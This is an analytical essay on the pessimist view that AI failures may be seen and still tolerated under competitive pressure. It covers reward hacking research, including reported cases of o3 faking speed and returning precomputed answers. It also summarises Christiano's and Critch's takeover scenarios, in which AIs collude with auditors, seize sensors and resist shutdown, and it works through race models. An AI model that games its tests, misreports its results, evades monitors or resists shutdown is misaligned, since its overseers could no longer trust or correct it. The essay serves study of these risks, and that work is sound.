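# Visible but tolerated AI failures: the pessimist case from competitive pressure

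## What does it mean for an AI failure to be seen and still tolerated?

AI safety researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would begin. In the version most people have heard, a powerful system turns on its makers without warning. In a less familiar version, AI systems do the wrong thing in plain sight, and people notice, but companies, customers and governments leave much of it uncorrected because correction is expensive and their rivals are not paying for it. Meanwhile, society hands the systems more and more work, until nobody can take it back.

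Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early and influential statement of this visible-but-tolerated view. Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, describes a slower decline instead of the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The view is at least as pessimistic about institutions as about technology, but it starts with how developers train AI models.

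### Training on a score

Developers train modern AI models partly through reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring has to rely on something a computer or human rater can check quickly. What people want is often hard to check, so developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gives some everyday examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code.

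A proxy can do harm only when there is a way to score well without doing the job, and there usually is. Proxy gaming means improving the proxy without delivering what it stands for. When an AI does this to its training or test score, researchers call it reward hacking.

People were gaming proxies long before AI. Christiano gives the example of a city that wants less crime. Its mayor sees the number of recorded crimes, which police can lower without preventing any. In Washington, D.C., the police publish a daily report covering nine categories of felony. In *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, a district commander described reporting a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the daily report. Superiors replied that it was endangerment with a firearm, which does not appear there. The Washington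 Times (2026) reported that an internal police investigation had found that a captain downgraded 360 theft reports to an offence not on the public list. The captain blamed pressure from command staff.

Some caution is in order, since the committee's majority was also defending President Trump's takeover of the city's police. The city's inspector general reached a milder verdict after reviewing data from 2015 through 2025. According to Fields (2026), *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, the review found that controls had broken down but did not indicate fraud or intent. The dispute over motive matters a good deal to the officers involved, but less to the general point that a number on which people's jobs depend can drift away from what it measures.

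Training AI models to fix software bugs offers a clear equivalent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup. Developers collect old bugs from public software projects, along with the programmers' repairs. They give the model the unrepaired code and a description of the bug, then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model earns the reward if its code passes. But it may also be able to pass by altering or deleting tests, by recognising the test inputs and returning canned answers, or by making the program stop early and report success. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so it reinforces a fake repair that passes as much as a real one.

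*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives examples of this. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timing relied on, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

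Misunderstanding the user's intent does not explain o3's cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched what the user intended, it answered no every time. Telling o3 not to cheat also made little difference. In METR's figures for one task, which Rogero reprints, o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of attempts, with or without a request not to cheat in the prompt.

o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, but the behaviour has persisted. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested a small open model on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution has to fail and any pass is a hack. The model had first gone through character training, which aims to give a model a settled set of values, but this did not prevent the hacking.

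### Three tests for tolerance

A tolerated failure is one that the people responsible for the system know about, could reduce by giving something up, and leave in place.

People can tolerate a failure only if they know about it. If a model games its tests so subtly that every reviewer approves the work, the danger may be serious, but no one is tolerating it.

A failure counts as tolerated only if a way to reduce it is available, which excludes failures that nobody yet knows how to fix. This condition is the hardest to judge from outside. METR saw the same reward hacking in models from several developers and took this as a sign that it may not be easy to solve, since developers have some incentive to solve a problem that hurts their users and therefore their revenue. The persistence of a failure is therefore weak evidence of tolerance on its own, because the company may be unable rather than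 unwilling to fix it.

Two clarifications make the condition more usable:

- It asks for a reduction, not a cure. Rogero concludes that nobody has found a remedy for reward hacking that holds up as models become more capable, but also that researchers generally agree that making tests harder to exploit reduces it. A developer that knew this and skipped the work would be tolerating the difference.
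- Withholding the model cannot count as the available reduction. If it did, every known failure in every product on sale would qualify, and the line between unwilling and unable would vanish. There has to be a known measure that makes the failure rarer in a model people go on using.

The last condition, leaving the failure in place, is a matter of degree and of time. The police of England and Wales are an example. In 2014 their inspectorate, HMIC, reported in *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* that forces were failing to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. Many people inside the forces already knew something was wrong. Of 8,600 officers and staff who said they made recording decisions, 39 percent told the inspectors that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions, and a number of forces admitted this when asked. Tolerance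 did not account for the whole shortfall. HMIC found relatively little firm evidence of undue pressure to manipulate figures, and mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. By the end of that year the problem was fully public, and the national statistics regulator had withdrawn the figures' "National Statistics" designation, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR launches review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics* recounts.

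The failure later shrank. According to HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the same inspectorate under its present name, forces recorded an estimated 94.8 percent of crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5 percent in 2014. This took effort from inspectors, who audited and graded all 43 forces, and from officers, who needed training. Recording crime properly also makes a force's area look more dangerous in the statistics than a neighbouring area where the force does not. Some of the failure remains, since roughly 285,000 crimes went unrecorded in the year to March 2025. But a decade later, forces no longer tolerated most of the under-recording they had tolerated in 2013, which means that tolerance can end without a catastrophe.

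### The argument in five steps

Pessimists think AI will go differently. Their argument has five steps, and each of them stands or falls on different evidence.

1. AI failures show before they become catastrophic. Many have so far. METR noted that the models it tested described their hacks openly, and that the programs they wrote usually broke in obvious ways. What bears most directly on this step is the companies' own record: which known failures have they released in their models?

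2. Correcting the failures is costly. METR's filters for suspicious runs raised so many false alarms that people had to review the flagged runs by hand, and telling a clever optimisation from a cheat often took specialist knowledge. Delayed releases cost money too, and a model that stops gaming its tests may post lower scores for a while. The question for this step is why a developer that sees a failure would leave it in place, and whether cost is really the reason.

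3. Whoever makes the correction bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A developer that holds back a model for safety's sake may lose customers to a competitor, and the competitor enjoys the lower risk of catastrophe just as much. This is competitive pressure: the loss of money, position or security that a developer or a state expects if it slows down and its rivals do not. In *What failure looks like*, states that put on the brakes quickly fall behind economically and militarily. The obvious check is whether AI companies have ever paid to correct problems when rivals did not.

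4. Developers therefore reach for patches, fixes that remove a known failure but leave its underlying cause. Suppose a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it hacking. METR warns that this discourages hacking somewhat, but also rewards whatever hacking the monitor misses. The failures people notice go away, and confidence rises. When do repeated small fixes like this solve the problem, and when do they only postpone it? Much of the technical disagreement sits here.

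5. Dependence on AI grows until correction is no longer possible. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk, points out that a world full of fast, expert AI systems becomes hard for people to understand, and that people are likely to automate the work of understanding it as well. They would then be relying on AI to tell them what needed correcting. This step needs an account of how failures that everyone can see could add up to a loss of control. It also has to survive two challenges: a serious accident might end the tolerance first, and very fast progress might leave no time for a gradual build-up at all.

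A reader could accept the first three steps and still expect nothing worse than a lot of bad software, since many industries sell products with known defects. The catastrophe requires the last two steps, that patches leave the cause in place and that nobody can reverse the dependence on AI. Someone who rejects either of those has no reason to share the pessimists' conclusion, however careless AI companies turn out to be.

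The claim about who pays and who benefits also looks too simple. Customers whose code does not work can switch suppliers, so a developer that fixes reward hacking keeps a good part of the benefit. The incentive to fix a failure is much weaker when it harms people who are not customers, or when the developer can see it and the buyer cannot. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company responsible. The argument therefore implies that companies will neglect some failures much more than others, rather than neglect them all.

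### Silent onset, tolerance and timely repair

One rival to this view is silent onset, which holds that dangerous misalignment, meaning an AI's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intend, will not show until it is too late. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* starts from assumptions that suit this view. It assumes, as a starting point for discussion and not as a forecast, that companies put real effort into making their models behave safely day to day but are not especially vigilant about a takeover. Fixing everyday failures could then even mislead developers, since an assistant's good behavior tells them little about what the same system would do with more power. Optimists, by contrast, agree with the tolerance pessimists that problems will mostly show, but expect companies, customers and regulators to fix them in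 time, roughly as the inspectors did with British crime records. The pessimists can answer that the repair took a decade, and that AI systems, unlike crime records, become more capable every few months. These positions overlap in places. The second half of *What failure looks like*, for example, describes AI systems that seek influence while looking as innocuous as possible, which is close to silent onset. Still, a year with few visible failures does little to reassure someone who expects silent onset, whereas optimists and tolerance pessimists both expect plenty of visible failures and disagree about what happens once somebody has to pay to fix them.

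## How could failures that everyone can see add up to a loss of control?

Pessimists have written scenarios to show how failures as limited as a factory deceiving its auditors could lead to the end of human control. These scenarios are invented histories that begin in a world much like today's. They do not prove what will happen, but their writers have to explain why the people who noticed the trouble did not stop it. Other researchers have spent several years looking for flaws in those explanations.

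### When the measurable goal wins

The first part of *What failure looks like* argues that trial and error works only for goals whose results can be measured quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't do this, because nothing measurable next week will show whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can do the two tasks. Companies and governments that want to use it have to give it measurable proxies, such as profit or fewer complaints.

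In Christiano's account, the proxies work well at first but later stop tracking what they stood for. Corporations come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces suppress complaints and hide their own failures. Investors who want their money to do good get advisers who only convince them that it has. Much of this happens in the open. Much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong, and populist movements push for reform without quite knowing what to change. Experts disagree, because people really are getting richer and a machine that bends the rules for profit does not look very different from a company lobbying against the public interest.

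For a while, people keep up by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Then the repair work becomes too complicated for them and they automate it, which means giving the repair system a measurable goal of its own. Any state that slows down alone still falls behind, and millions of AI systems eventually resist large reforms, which would lower their scores.

One reader of the post expected people to solve this part by default, because they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning as well as to run their companies. The pessimist has to answer that good reasoning is also hard to measure, so training might produce an AI that makes people feel wiser without improving their reasoning. Nobody has shown that training must have this result.

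Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asks why people who can see that things are going badly could not turn back, a question the original post mostly skipped. Clarke gives several reasons. Whoever stops first loses out to competitors, and the people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. The headline statistics all look good because the systems are raising them, so sceptics can point to little more than a feeling. Society also comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them. Clarke compares this to electricity. If a study concluded that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, engineers would look for ways to modify the grid and other researchers would try to undermine the study, but hardly anyone would stop using it. Finally, the AI systems may resist correction, since a system scored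 on how safe people say they feel loses points when somebody turns it off.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe gained from the trade, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once settlers had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

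The parallel works well for the early stages, where every step looked sensible to the people taking it, but less well for the ending. The British had purposes and soldiers of their own from the start, whereas a program that games complaint figures has neither. In climate change, another of Clarke's examples, competition, lobbying and doubt delayed a response, but physics makes the damage permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, considered dependence and resistance by the AI systems the most important factors. If Shah is right, competition explains why people act late, but something else must explain why acting late does not work.

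### From decline to sudden break

The second part of *What failure looks like* offers an explanation based on systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Such a system has every reason to score well in training, because good scores lead people to use it more widely. It therefore makes itself useful while it is weak, and its score doesn't distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

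Christiano imagines some AI systems failing visibly before people lose control. An automated company runs off with the money, and a police system starts seizing resources and resists shutdown when people catch it misbehaving. People therefore know the danger in general terms, but they cannot tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. They may wait for a warning shot, an accident serious enough to show the danger but small enough to recover from. That accident may never come, because a society that is good at stopping small failures early may have no medium-sized ones to learn from.

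A single rogue AI system would not get far, since other systems would block it or alert people, but many might fail together. In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or a coup, where joining is foolish while everyone expects the government to hold but carries little risk once enough others have joined. A war could trigger a joint failure by making it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. Earlier corrections might also make things worse, much as penalising the hacks a monitor catches can reward the ones it misses. Christiano did not claim to know whether a model marked down for wrecking a server would learn to leave servers alone or to misbehave only on a scale that nobody can correct afterwards.

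The comparison with a coup also supports an objection. One commenter on *What failure looks like* pointed out that every world leader could stage a coup at the same moment, yet they do not. The AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from chaos. Another commenter replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at around the same time without any strong pact between them. On this view, today's leaders hold back mainly because they would gain little. A sudden break therefore requires AI systems with aims that are better served by a catastrophe than by business as usual, and ordinary proxy gaming is not enough to show that they will have such aims.

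Christiano called the slow half of his story "going out with a whimper", and a Vox article interpreted it as a future in which people become irrelevant but nobody attacks them. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments that this kind of writing misleads readers. He argued that by that stage every effective army will consist of robots, so AI systems with the wrong goals will control military force, and people could not win it back even if they united. Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He still did not want to focus on robot armies, because he thought failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, and the last chance to prevent it would be in the earlier, duller period. Even if people lose control gradually,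 as in these scenarios, the result may not be mild.

### A society that fixes what it finds

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published two years later in 2021, describes a scenario in which competent people do keep patching the failures. ("Outer" alignment concerns whether training rewards the right thing, as opposed to whether the model comes to pursue what training rewards.) AI systems run factories and investment funds, design drones and help the Pentagon decide what to buy. Before long, nobody can tell whether a factory design is good by looking at it, so people judge by results. The company pays its shareholders, the products sell, and American cities stay safe in the war games.

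Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser invests its client's money in a Ponzi scheme, and regulators close the fund only after many people have lost a lot of money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, while the city's communications are corrupted to show that all is well.

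People notice all of these failures and fix them easily. Trainers penalize an adviser heavily if an investment later proves to be a fraud. When someone corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures and add a penalty. They watch the city by satellite as well as listening to its messages. The models learn that a good report today earns little reward if it will look suspicious next year. People then audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and make sure a hundred other cameras will record anyone who tampers with one. When people face theft, kidnapping and extortion by untraceable drones, governments bring in rules and surveillance that make attacks traceable, and the threat recedes.

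None of these repairs changes the systems' goal, which is that nobody ever reports a problem. A lack of reports was good evidence of a lack of problems while people still understood the factories and the sensors, but it stops being so once machines design, build and maintain the sensors too. For a time, watchdog systems can explain why an obscure development should worry people, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to find scary stories can always find one, and gradually people become unable to tell the real ones from the bogus ones and grow numb to both. If they investigate, some AI auditors say there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always say there is one but cannot demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. In the end, machines take over the sensors and data centres, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries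 to intervene.

For much of the story, people could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

These people tolerate few failures, since they repair each one soon after finding it. But every repair makes the systems more complicated, and they accept understanding those systems less and less. This is harder for an optimist to answer than a story about careless companies, because more diligence of the same kind would not have changed the outcome.

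Christiano did not think this was the most likely course of events. He said that in his story he had made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile for each. He was "a bit skeptical that our society would be even this competent and unified". He thought a family of messier stories was likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, people yell at each other, and the systems for correcting problems break down.

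The story may be weakest in assuming that no AI would expose the plan to seize the cameras. One reader asked why an inspector AI would not do so for a large reward. Christiano replied that if anyone could explain the plan to people, people would already have trained systems to do so. The plan would therefore have to look acceptable to people even after critics had pointed out every catch, perhaps because it relied on machinery too complex for anyone to follow. He said this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his default view. He also thought it more likely that there would be enough time beforehand for AI to help solve the alignment problem. The story therefore depends heavily on people losing the ability to tell a sound warning from a false one, because as long as they have that ability, they can still avoid losing control.

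### Competition as the culprit

Christiano's stories start from something wrong inside the AI systems. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wanted people to look at the market around them as well. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he told several versions of a story he called the Production Web.

In one version, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms trade increasingly with one another, and because human-run banks are too slow for them, they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Board members worry because they can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, but the courts are little help, because American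 antitrust law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are not yet worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies go on to use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments do react, demanding regular reports on what the companies are spending money on and why. But some countries choose looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all.

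Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different moments, and if one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. If AI development works like this, aligning or shutting down a single company will not stop it, because another company will take its place. Critch also counts races between AI companies to cut safety standards as such a process, and researchers have modelled these races mathematically.

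Christiano thought the story left out what it most needed to explain. A company that really served its shareholders would also automate, join the same trading network and grow about as fast. It would then give the proceeds to its owners, who presumably want to stay alive. In his view, the story needed to explain when such a company would start spending the money on something else, and why an honest automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board if all the companies were heading for disaster. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to make any company fall behind. Suppose the average saver saves 99 percent of income and one owner saves only 95 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to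 a third, which strengthens his argument.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, which antitrust law may make harder. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a clear case of misalignment, and exactly what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

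This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word and partly about facts. Another participant suggested that the two men might be imagining very different meetings. If a few people can fix the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition must be extremely intense to prevent the meetings. If fixing it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, the misalignment was already serious. In either case, Critch's board is a nearly perfect example of tolerance, because its members know about the drift and could reduce it by accepting a slower company, but choose not to.

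Shulman doubted that governments would let things go so far. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced over $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China over $14 trillion. These governments are few enough to strike a bargain, and they regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would tell them what was coming. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other this century into giving up control of their technology, and that the race would end in human extinction.

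Shulman still called competition the main reason why anyone would give badly aligned AI systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. That is enough for the visible-but-tolerated view, which requires only that competition be strong enough to keep people using AI systems they know to be unfaithful. The view could hold even if competition would not be deadly when every AI faithfully serves its owner.

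### Losing influence while every AI does its job

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend the stronger claim that people could lose control even if each AI follows its instructions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes hint at what happens when this need weakens, since they can give less attention to their citizens. If AI can do nearly all of the work, every economy, culture and state will need people less.

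At first, people would see jobs disappear, but they might also see rapid growth, less crime and better public services. Many would object, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss several remedies they might try. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend for their income on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, it gains power over what the public hears and believes. If voters get more power over the state, AI-made culture can influence the state more by influencing voters. Each remedy protects one institution by relying more on another, which is under the same pressure to replace people. Companies can also use their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion.

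This argument is related to the visible-but-tolerated view rather than a clear example of it. It does not require an AI to game a test or disobey an instruction, so evidence about reward hacking does little to support or undermine it.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) first disputes the economics. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. People who still have money would also still influence which films, ideas and companions succeed. Davidson accepts that most people might lose out badly, but calls this a concentration of power in a few human hands. To show that all humans would lose control, the theory's proponents must also explain how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose it, despite having truthful AI assistants to warn them. Davidson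 guesses that the loss of all human control with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that the process would be slow enough for people to study it and respond while it was happening.

Replying under Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors argued that owning something on paper does not amount to controlling it. The example was Britain's tax authority, which descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. It still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who now has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose this power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave up powers with such examples in mind. If AI took power in a similar way, there would be plenty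 of open conflict before humans lost control.

A second author argued that making AI safer might greatly reduce its performance. If so, competition would stop people from adopting a solution to alignment even after someone had found one. This argument is no longer about well-behaved AI, and it is very similar to Critch's case of the impatient board.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them. Companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, and people adopt ideologies in which handing the future to machines is no great loss. The few who object look like cranks with a grudge. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large cultural change was unlikely. Even so, the scenario weakens the argument from truthful assistants, because their warnings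 help only people who want to hear them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička reads the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe as all making matters worse. But people have historically fought over new technologies and steered them. They may even react before a technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, and perhaps to reverse.

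The complaint is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down, but this would happen late in the process. They say less about the earlier years, when workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government. However, Jedlička shows only that opposition is likely, not that it would succeed.

### Cruder proxies and more accidents

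Clarke returned to these scenarios in 2021 with Sammy Martin, and they put three of them on one scale. They suggested thinking of training as giving an AI a "sensory window" on the world, like a huge bank of camera feeds together with human ratings and figures such as GDP. Training favours systems that make the view through this window look good, regardless of what happens outside it.

In the first part of Christiano's 2019 account, people can see much of the world in detail. Faking everything they see is difficult, so the world still looks fairly good to them even as they lose influence. Clarke and Martin gave roughly even odds that AI systems would leave some people alone in this scenario. People see less in Christiano's 2021 story, and machines can eventually seize the sensors. They see the least in the Production Web, since its companies aim at output and do not even seek human approval.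 Clarke and Martin regarded extinction as the only likely outcome in that scenario.

A smaller window also means more accidents before any loss of control. An AI that has learned to seek good ratings from people will avoid many kinds of harm that would lower those ratings. One that has learned only to maximise output has no such reason to avoid them, so it should cause more damage, and sooner. People would then carry on only if the competitive pressure were stronger, or if progress were so fast that they had little time to react. This assumes that companies release AI systems before those systems are clever enough to foresee that they would be shut down after an accident. Clarke and Martin thought this plausible, because companies have an incentive to release a product as soon as it is profitable.

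The comparison exposes a tension in the visible-but-tolerated view. The more often and more severely AI systems fail, the more likely everyone is to notice, but the harder it is to believe that everyone will carry on. Patches can ease this tension. Unless the problem has what Martin and Clarke call high hackability, meaning that fixing failures case by case is enough, each patch prevents some accidents but leaves their cause in place. With fewer accidents, it takes less competitive pressure to keep people going. But by then much of the danger is no longer visible, so the outcome is close to what the silent-onset view would predict, even though the failures were visible at first.

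## Why would a developer that sees a failure leave it in place?

In the pessimists' scenarios, people who could correct a failure leave it in place because they would bear the burden of correcting it while their rivals shared the benefit. Simple arithmetic shows when this is enough reason not to act.

Suppose n developers sell AI systems with the same known failure. Fixing it costs a developer c, in engineering time, delay and perhaps lower test scores. That developer gains p from customers who notice the improvement and pay for it. The fix also reduces the expected harm to each of the n developers by b. The harm might be a scandal that frightens customers away from the whole industry, or a catastrophe that destroys it. A developer that cares only about its own profits will make the fix if p + b is greater than c, but the developers as a group gain if p + nb is greater than c.

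Take three developers, with c = 10, b = 4 and p = 1. Acting alone, a developer gets back 1 + 4 = 5 for its 10, so the failure stays. Yet the fix is worth 1 + 12 = 13 to the three of them together. If all three made it, each would come out 3 ahead, but each would do better still by leaving the work to the other two:

| Developers that make the fix | Result for each that does | Result for each that does not |
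|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | – |

Whatever the others do, a developer is 5 better off doing nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If p is 7 instead, a developer acting alone gets back 11 for the 10 it spends, so it makes the fix. The only change is that customers care more about the failure, which is as dangerous to the industry as before. Markets therefore correct the failures that customers notice, but tend to leave harms that fall on other people or arrive late. Suppose p is 1 again, but the harm is ten years away. If developers discount the future at 10 percent a year, b shrinks from 4 to about 1.5. The fix is then worth less than 6 to the three developers together, so even as a group they would no longer pay for it. And p can be negative, as when users prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

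### Closing the gap

With p = 1, a fix that costs the developer 10 returns only 5. Liability law could close the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the fix would spare customers harm worth 20. If every victim could win in court, the developer would save 20 in damages, which is more than enough to justify the fix. If only one in five could prove that the AI was to blame, the developer would save 4, bringing its total return to 9, and would leave the failure in place. Liability is also weakest for the disasters that worry pessimists most, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and no one could sue after human extinction.

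A regulator could require the fix and fine developers that skip it. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 25 to deter them. Each developer is 3 better off under a rule that everybody obeys than under no rule, so a selfish company may want the rule. Political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who has modelled the AI race, suggests in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this may explain why some AI companies publicly call for regulation.

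Rivals could also make an agreement. If new failures keep turning up, developers can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate in future. A developer that keeps its word earns 3 every round, while one that cheats earns 8 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if a developer values the next round's profit at 62.5 percent or more of this round's. If cheating takes two rounds to detect, the threshold rises to about 79 percent, so secrecy makes an agreement harder to sustain.

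A developer with a comfortable lead may not need any of this. Suppose 6 of the 10 that the fix costs is business the developer would lose to rivals while the fix delays a release. If no rival will have a comparable product for a year, the fix costs only 4 and brings back 5, so the developer makes it. Once a rival catches up, the cost goes back to 10, which is more than the fix brings back.

The example leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. If b were 2 instead of 4, and the fix also spared the public harm worth 100, three developers would together gain 1 + 6 = 7, so even a perfect agreement among them would leave the failure in place. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. Liability and regulation can make developers account for the public's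 losses, but rivals who reach an agreement among themselves have no particular reason to do so.

The example also assumes that developers know b. In practice they have to guess, and they may guess low, especially once they are used to a defect that has not hurt anybody yet. The example adds up the benefits of separate fixes, although one developer's fix may protect hardly anyone if a single unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe. It also holds the cost constant, when much of the real cost depends on what rivals do next. Researchers use models of racing to try to work out how rivals' behavior affects that cost.

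### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

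A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more often a team wins through capability rather than by cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep lowering s until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en),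 or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk. Every team in this equilibrium understands the danger and accepts it only because it is competing with the others, so the equilibrium is a formal version of a tolerated failure.

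The most surprising result concerns what teams know about one another. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities chooses a compromise level of safety. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how much safety it can choose and still win, which is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. A close race removes the spare time that the example's comfortable leader had. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability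 matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

Some of this depends on strong assumptions: teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, the team with the best score always wins, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Researchers have since relaxed all three.

### Does knowing about rivals make a race safer?

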